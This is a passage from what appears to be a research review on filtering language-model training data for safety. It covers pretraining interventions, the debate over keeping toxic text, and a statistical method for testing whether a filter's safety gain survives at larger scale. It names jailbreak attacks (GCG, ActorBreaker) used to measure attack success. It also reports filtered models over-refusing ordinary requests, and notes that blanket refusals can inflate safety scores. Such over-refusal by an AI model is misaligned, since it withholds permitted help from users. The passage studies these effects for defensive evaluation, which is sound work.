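| At the beginning | 0 | 600 billion | 37.2 |
| After 20% | 120 billion | 480 billion | 36.7 |
| After 60% | 360 billion | 240 billion | 35.6 |
| Never | 600 billion | 0 | 36.1 |

With ordinary sampling, the pretrained models whose safety interventions started after 20% or 60% of pretraining had the lowest attack success rates, and the model trained only on safe text had the highest. The intermediate starts also did best after instruction tuning and against GCG attacks. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning was best, probably because the model then had longer to learn the tag. The results are less clear after fine-tuning on school maths problems. According to the paper's summary, starting after 20% to 60% is best, but according to the caption to the corresponding results, 0% or 20% is best.

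I wouldn't use these percentages to plan a larger run. A later start also means less safety data, so timing and quantity changed together. A 20% delay was 120 billion tokens here but would be almost 4.8 trillion for Beam, and the experiment doesn't show whether the percentage or the number of tokens matters. The reported spread comes from sampling answers repeatedly, so it doesn't show how much the results of a second pretraining run would differ.

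The poor result for the model trained only on safe text is also weaker evidence against filtering than it seems, because its training data left out the refusals and explanations given to the other three models as well as the harmful text. A fairer test of filtering would add the same refusals to the safe corpus.

### The case for keeping some toxic data

Kenneth Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that the corpus should include some toxic text. In their view, training on toxic text gives a model a clearer representation of toxicity, which makes toxic behaviour easier to remove after pretraining. A model trained without it may represent toxicity too poorly to avoid it. This would explain why, in both their experiments and those of Maini and colleagues, safety-trained models were sometimes more vulnerable to certain attacks if their pretraining data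 had been filtered. Both groups used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the argument applies to behavioural tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A model can learn rudeness or a readiness to comply from almost any large body of text, so deleting the worst examples doesn't remove the behaviour. But a laboratory technique appears in few documents, and a model trained without them can't easily work it out. On this view, a developer should filter out dangerous facts but keep or rewrite examples of bad behaviour.

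Rathi and Radford's results support this only in part. They taught their filtered 1.8-billion-parameter chat models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. Models trained with token removal refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. But the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Medicine is knowledge rather than a propensity, so the type of content can't be the whole explanation.

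Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model learns to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. Medical terms are unfamiliar after token removal, so the model only has to refuse when they appear. But toxic text mostly uses ordinary words, which a filtered model has trained on many times in other contexts. Their filtered models were also worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, as this account predicts. If the account is right, a filtered model could learn to refuse a whole forbidden subject but would struggle to refuse only the dangerous part of it.

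The disagreement is therefore partly about what the developer wants the model to do. Filtering may suit a model that should never help with a narrow technical subject, but a model that must discuss hatred or violence sensibly probably needs some examples of them in its training data. None of these experiments shows how much toxic text is useful, or whether a larger model needs a smaller share of it.

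### When good data run out

Filtering also discards text that could make a model more capable. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied this effect with ordinary quality filters, which remove repetitive pages, pages in other languages and other text that developers consider poor. With enough compute, training on the unfiltered corpus gave a lower loss than training on any of the filtered versions they tested.

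The result depends on data being scarce. Mohri and colleagues drew a pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and trained on it repeatedly. The stricter the filter, the more times the model trains on what is left. The table shows the number of repetitions in a run of 10 billion tokens, calculated from the share of the data that each filter keeps.

| Version of the pool | Tokens left | Passes in a 10-billion-token run |
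|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 670 million | 15 |
| Pages with common English words | 338 million | 30 |
| Pages without much repetition | 304 million | 33 |
| English pages | 189 million | 53 |
| RefinedWeb, a combination of such filters | 87 million | 115 |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds a quality classifier | 14 million | 711 |

Earlier work found that repeating data brings diminishing returns after about four passes. A small or brief run still benefits from cleaner text because it never exhausts the good pages. A large model that trains long enough learns most of what the good pages offer and can then gain more from the poor ones. In these experiments, models of 330 million parameters or more eventually did better with the unfiltered pool. For the 15-million-parameter model, four of the five filters still gave better results than the unfiltered pool after 100 billion tokens.

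Mohri and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and pools of up to 10 billion tokens. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the unfiltered pool overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion and ten passes through 10 billion. Larger pools therefore need disproportionately more compute before filtering stops helping. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, they project that filtering would stop helping at about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest pretraining runs. Two ways of fitting the trend agree closely, but both extrapolate to a pool 24,000 times larger than the largest one tested.

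Mohri and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text and scores on general benchmarks but did not test any of the models for safety, so their results don't show whether safety filtering is useful. A clear, accurate guide to a dangerous procedure may be excellent training text by those measures. The results may, however, add to the worry about documents that a filter misses. Large models benefited even from extra web pages with the words in random order, so they might also learn from scattered fragments of dangerous material.

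Mohri and colleagues use a simple linear model to explain why size helps. It has to learn k tasks, each with one pattern to fit, and inputs from different tasks never overlap. If the model has rank r, which limits how many independent patterns it can represent, the lowest possible error is

noise + Σ_{j>r} σ_j²

where the σ_j are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. A small model has to leave some patterns out. Once r reaches k, the sum is zero, and a task based on poor text no longer interferes with the others.

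That explanation requires the model to be able to tell from the input whether the text that follows is good or bad. Mohri and colleagues don't expect a larger model to help when the same input is paired with a wrong answer, as in a corpus that repeatedly calls Copenhagen the capital of France. A harmful answer to a request that the model should refuse seems closer to this case. A larger model might therefore train on poor writing without getting worse, but still learn to comply with harmful requests.

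While good text is plentiful, a developer can replace each document that a safety filter removes. Once a training run makes several passes through all the available text, each deletion removes information the model could have used, so the filter's precision matters more. In *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Adding a classifier, and removing only the documents it rated more likely dangerous than not, reduced that to 0.94%. The classifier therefore rated almost nine-tenths of the documents the blocklist removed as probably harmless. Token filtering could lose even less useful text because it keeps the harmless parts of each document.

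A model may nevertheless lose little from filtering. The loosest filter that Mohri and colleagues tested discarded half of the pool, so their results don't show how much a model would lose from a filter that removes 1% or even 8%.

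## How to test whether a safety gain will hold at a larger scale

No published experiment varies pool size and model size separately over a wide range while measuring safety, so a team that wants to filter data for a larger run has to do its own test. This is feasible for fine-tuning, because the team can estimate a trend from a few sizes that it can train.

### Measures and training runs

The team should choose its measures before it trains anything, because anyone who tries many tests and reports only the best result can mistake noise for a gain. It needs at least two kinds of attack, plus tests of over-refusal and of the ability the fine-tuning is meant to improve. GCG and ActorBreaker, which Reddy and colleagues used, are a good pair because GCG requires access to the model's weights, while ActorBreaker needs only a conversation.

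The team should also decide before the test how much capability it is willing to lose. If the limit is two points, the whole confidence interval for the loss should lie below two points. Finding no statistically significant loss is not enough, because a small test can miss a large loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also sets its limits in advance.

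Each combination of pool and model then needs three arms, one trained on all the data, one on a random subset and one on the selected subset. The safety gain is the difference in safety between the last two. Without the random arm, Shen and colleagues would have credited SEAL with a large safety improvement at a keep ratio of 20%, where random selection did just as well.

The arms should train for the same number of steps, or the team can report results for both equal steps and equal passes. With a pool of 100,000 examples and batches of 100, two passes take 2,000 steps on all the data but only 1,600 on an 80% subset. Comparing the arms after equal passes would therefore mix the effect of the data with that of the extra steps, as *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* warns. Matching the 2,000 steps would take 2.5 passes over the subset. But if training makes a single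 pass, holding steps equal makes the all-data arm redundant, because a run that stops after 80% of a shuffled pool has trained on a random 80%, just as the random arm does.

Changing the learning rate can reverse which of two datasets looks better, so Wang and colleagues recommend tuning the settings separately for each dataset. Using the same learning rate for both is less risky here, because a random 80% and a selected 80% of one pool share about four-fifths of their examples. The team could tune the rate on the random subset at each model size, then repeat one comparison at another rate.

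The stopping point can also change the result. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, harmfulness generally rose during the first two passes over the training data and then fell. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, it rose or stayed level over five passes. A fixed rule, such as keeping the version with the best score on the intended task, prevents the team from choosing whichever version favours the filter.

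### A grid of 162 runs

A useful grid has three pool sizes, three model sizes and two model families. With three arms and three random seeds, it takes

3 × 3 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 162 runs

Each smaller pool should be a random sample of the next larger one, with the same mix of data. The keep ratio and the scoring method should stay fixed. Each seed, which sets the random choices in training such as the order of the examples, should also draw its own random subset.

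The runs differ greatly in how much compute they use. The table shows each combination's share of training compute, assuming that compute is proportional to parameters times examples. Each cell covers 18 runs.

| Pool size | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.5% | 22.5% | 60.1% |

Dropping small runs saves almost nothing. A team with a smaller budget could cut the grid in this order:

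| Cut | Runs left | Compute left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 162 | 100% |
| Train the all-data arm with one seed instead of three | 126 | 78% |
| In the second family, drop the four corners of the grid | 98 | 51% |
| In the first family, train the largest model on the largest pool only twice, once on random and once on selected data | 93 | 35% |

If the budget doesn't cover every run, the first thing to cut is the all-data arm, because measuring the safety gain doesn't require it. The next is the second model family's runs that pair the smallest or largest model with the smallest or largest pool. That family would still have three pool sizes for the middle model and three model sizes for the middle pool. The random arm and the third model size should stay whatever the budget.

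### The uncertainty of one comparison

If a model answers 40 of 100 test requests harmfully, the standard error of its ASR is

√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.049

or 4.9 percentage points. This treats the 100 requests as a random sample of all the requests that the test could have included, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. Suppose that the random arm has an ASR of 40% and the selected arm 33%. From these totals alone, the standard error of the difference is

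√(0.40 × 0.60 / 100 + 0.33 × 0.67 / 100) ≈ 0.068

The gain of 7 points is then only about one standard error, which is weak evidence.

However, both models answered the same requests, so the team can compare them request by request. Only the requests on which the models differ give information about the gain. The table shows two invented pairs of models. Both pairs have the same totals, but the models in one pair differ on more requests than the models in the other.

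| | Models that mostly agree | Models that often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both answer harmfully | 30 | 20 |
| Only the random arm does | 10 | 20 |
| Only the selected arm does | 3 | 13 |
| Neither does | 57 | 47 |
| Standard error of the gain | 3.5 points | 5.7 points |
| Chance of a split at least this uneven if the filter does nothing | 9% | 30% |
| Requests needed to detect a 7-point gain reliably | 200 | 520 |

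In the first column, the gain is two standard errors, which would normally just count as significant. But the exact probability for a 10–3 split is 9%, so the usual approximation is too optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a similar problem in simulated tests with 100 questions, where intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The approximation is worst for very safe models. If a model gives no harmful answers to 100 requests, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, extends to a true rate of 3.7%.

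The last row uses Miller's formula for the number of requests n that gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain δ at the 5% significance level:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the request-by-request differences. A gain of 3 points, roughly what SafeTulu achieved against GCG on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, would take about 1,100 requests even if the models mostly agreed. JailbreakBench, from which Reddy and colleagues took their requests, has 100.

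Reworded versions of the same request add less information than new requests would. If 100 requests each appear in five jailbreak versions and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the 500 answers give about as much information as 167 independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this kind of grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test with several questions per passage. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles both paired and grouped comparisons.

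### Why more seeds don't remove this error

Additional training runs reduce the noise from training, but every run still faces the same requests. Ignoring smaller terms, the variance of the measured gain is

(variance between requests) / n + (variance between training runs) / s

for n requests and s seeds. The table assumes that the filter's true effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of 30 points, and that the gain varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 3.

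| Seeds | Standard error with 100 requests | Standard error with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 1.5 |

With 100 requests, going from three seeds to ten barely reduces the error, while quadrupling the requests reduces it by a third without any more training. Reddy and colleagues' error bars cover the variation between three training runs, not the choice of requests. Three runs are also too few to estimate that variation well, so a 95% interval based on them alone has to extend 4.3 standard errors in each direction rather than 1.96.

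Training noise can still be large. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* describes five fine-tuning runs of a small Llama model on Dolly that differed only in their random seeds. After four passes through the data, the models fulfilled between 73% and 82% of 440 unsafe requests, depending on the seed. This was the widest spread in the experiments, so it overstates the usual noise, but it is as large as many gains reported in filtering studies.

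Even a single model can give different answers to the same request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that 5% to 12% of prompts switched between refusal and compliance across five seeds at a sampling temperature of zero, where a model should always pick its most probable next token. At a temperature of 1, where word choice is more random, 12% to 24% switched. Some of the switches came from the model that judged the answers.

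The team can sample several answers to each request and average their scores. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between requests, which triples in one of his examples.

The three random runs in each cell of the grid also provide a check on all of this noise without extra runs. Comparing any two runs from the same cell should show no gain on average. If they often differ by 7 points, a 7-point gain from the filter is weak evidence that the filter helped. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar check, comparing two sets of answers from one model. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

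### Errors by the judge

Most safety tests rely on another language model to judge whether each answer is harmful. If the true ASR is t, and the judge flags a share h of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones, the measured ASR is

t·h + (1 − t)·f

When the judge's hit rate (h) and false-positive rate (f) are the same in both arms, the measured gain is the true gain times (h − f). A judge with h = 0.9 and f = 0.2 turns a true gain of 10 points into 7, so constant errors shrink a gain but can't create one. Errors that differ between the arms can create a false gain. Suppose both arms have a true ASR of 30% and h stays at 0.9, but filtering changes the style of the answers and f falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The measured ASR then drops 7 points, from 41% to 34%, even though the true ASR is the same.

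Judges' error rates seem to vary between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers from four models under several attacks. When half of the answers were harmful, four widely used judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which Reddy and colleagues also used, correctly judged 45% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama's answers to direct requests and 58% of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma's. Answers from smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall, which could produce a false trend with model size.

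These accuracy figures are lower than they would be in an ordinary test, because the test used only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The test therefore left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But flagged answers are the ones that count towards an attack success rate (ASR), and people considered only 22% of these harmful.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged answers that really are harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers that the judge misses. It is better to have people label random samples of both flagged and unflagged answers from each arm, without telling them which arm each answer came from, at least for the smallest and largest models. Adding more judges does not replace human labels, since for several kinds of request the judges agreed almost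 unanimously and were still wrong. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) likewise measures both kinds of error and how they change with the style of the answers.

False alarms add up when an attack has many chances to succeed. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and an attack produces 15 harmless answers, the attack will count as successful 26% of the time, assuming independent errors. ActorBreaker scores have this weakness because one flagged answer is enough for an attack to count as successful.

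Damaged models can also produce answers that a judge misclassifies. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters learned to answer multiple-choice science questions with a single letter, and then answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard, the judge, labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The researchers recommend catching such answers by measuring perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to another language model.

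*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates use measurements that are invalid or not comparable. The grid therefore needs the same requests, attack effort, judge and definition of success in every cell.

### Fitting the trend

With a gain for every cell, the team can fit

gain = a + b·log₁₀(pool size / 100,000) + c·log₁₀(parameters / 3 billion) + d·(second family)

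The last variable is 1 for the second family and 0 for the first. The constant a is the gain for the first family in the middle of the grid, b is the change in the gain for a pool ten times larger, c is the change for a model ten times larger, and d is the difference between families. Logarithms are convenient because the sizes grow by multiplication, but the gain may not be linear in them.

The full grid measures the effect of pool size more precisely than that of model size, because its pools span a factor of 100 and its models only a factor of 8. If each cell's gain has an independent standard error of 4 points, the standard error is 1.2 points for b and 2.6 for c. But the errors are not independent, because every cell uses the same requests. The team can account for this by repeatedly resampling whole requests with replacement and refitting the formula each time. The spread of the fitted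 values shows how uncertain b and c are.

Two model sizes can't establish a trend, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. In the invented example below, all three patterns have a gain of 12 points at 1 billion parameters and 8 points at 8 billion, and they differ only in the gain measured at the middle size. The last column extends the line through the two larger models.

| Pattern | 1 billion | 3 billion | 8 billion | Projection for 70 billion |
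|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 12 | 9.9 | 8 | 3.8 |
| Early decline, then level | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Late decline | 12 | 12 | 8 | −0.8 |

Depending on the pattern, the filter could keep its full effect at 70 billion parameters or lose it entirely. Detecting a bend in the trend takes at least three model sizes, and with a standard error of 4 points, these three patterns would still be hard to tell apart. A team can test the formula by fitting it to every run except the largest model on the largest pool, writing down the prediction for that run, and only then training the model. An accurate prediction supports a modest extrapolation, but not one to a model a hundred times larger.

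### Absolute and relative gains

Larger models sometimes start out safer, which leaves less room for an absolute gain. In this invented case, the filter prevents a quarter of the harmful answers at both sizes:

| Model | Random subset | Selected subset | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 40% | 30% | 10 points | 25% |
| 8 billion parameters | 12% | 9% | 3 points | 25% |

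The absolute gain is the number of harmful answers the filter prevents per hundred requests, so it is the measure to use when deciding whether the filter is worth using. The relative gain is better for judging whether the filter still works as well as before. Extending the trend in absolute gain to 70 billion parameters gives −4.3 points, which would mean the filter makes that model less safe, a conclusion the data don't support. A fit to the logarithm of the ratio between the harmful-answer rates with and without the filter would instead predict another 25% reduction.

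A relative gain is harder to measure when the rates are low. Without pairing, it takes about 350 requests to detect the difference between 40% and 30%, but about 1,600 to detect the difference between 12% and 9%. At very low rates, a change in one or two answers can change the relative gain a lot. A stronger attack would raise both rates and make the comparison easier, if the team uses it for every model size. Publishing the ASR for both arms lets readers calculate either kind of gain.

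### Signs of a false result

A gain can look convincing in every cell and still come from something other than better data.

| Warning sign | How it can mislead | Check |
|---|---|---|
| No random baseline | Training on less data may explain the whole improvement | Add the random arm |
| A different judge for some runs | The new judge may flag fewer answers | Judge all the stored answers again with one judge |
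| A reference set that overlaps the test | The filter may remove only the kinds of harm that the test covers | Remove near-copies, and leave one category of harm out of the reference set but keep it in the test |
| More refusals of everything | A model that refuses an extra fifth of all requests at random lowers its ASR from 40% to 32% | Compare over-refusal and performance on ordinary tasks |
| A gain that vanishes after further fine-tuning | The filter may protect the model only until its next training run | Fine-tune both arms on the same new dataset and test them again |

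The reference set that Reddy and colleagues used has a label for each kind of harm, so leaving out a category would be easy.

For the last check, the new dataset must be large enough to make the random arm measurably less safe. If neither arm changes, the test doesn't show whether the gain would survive further fine-tuning. If both become equally unsafe, the filter may still help a team that deploys the model as it is, but not one whose customers will fine-tune it again.
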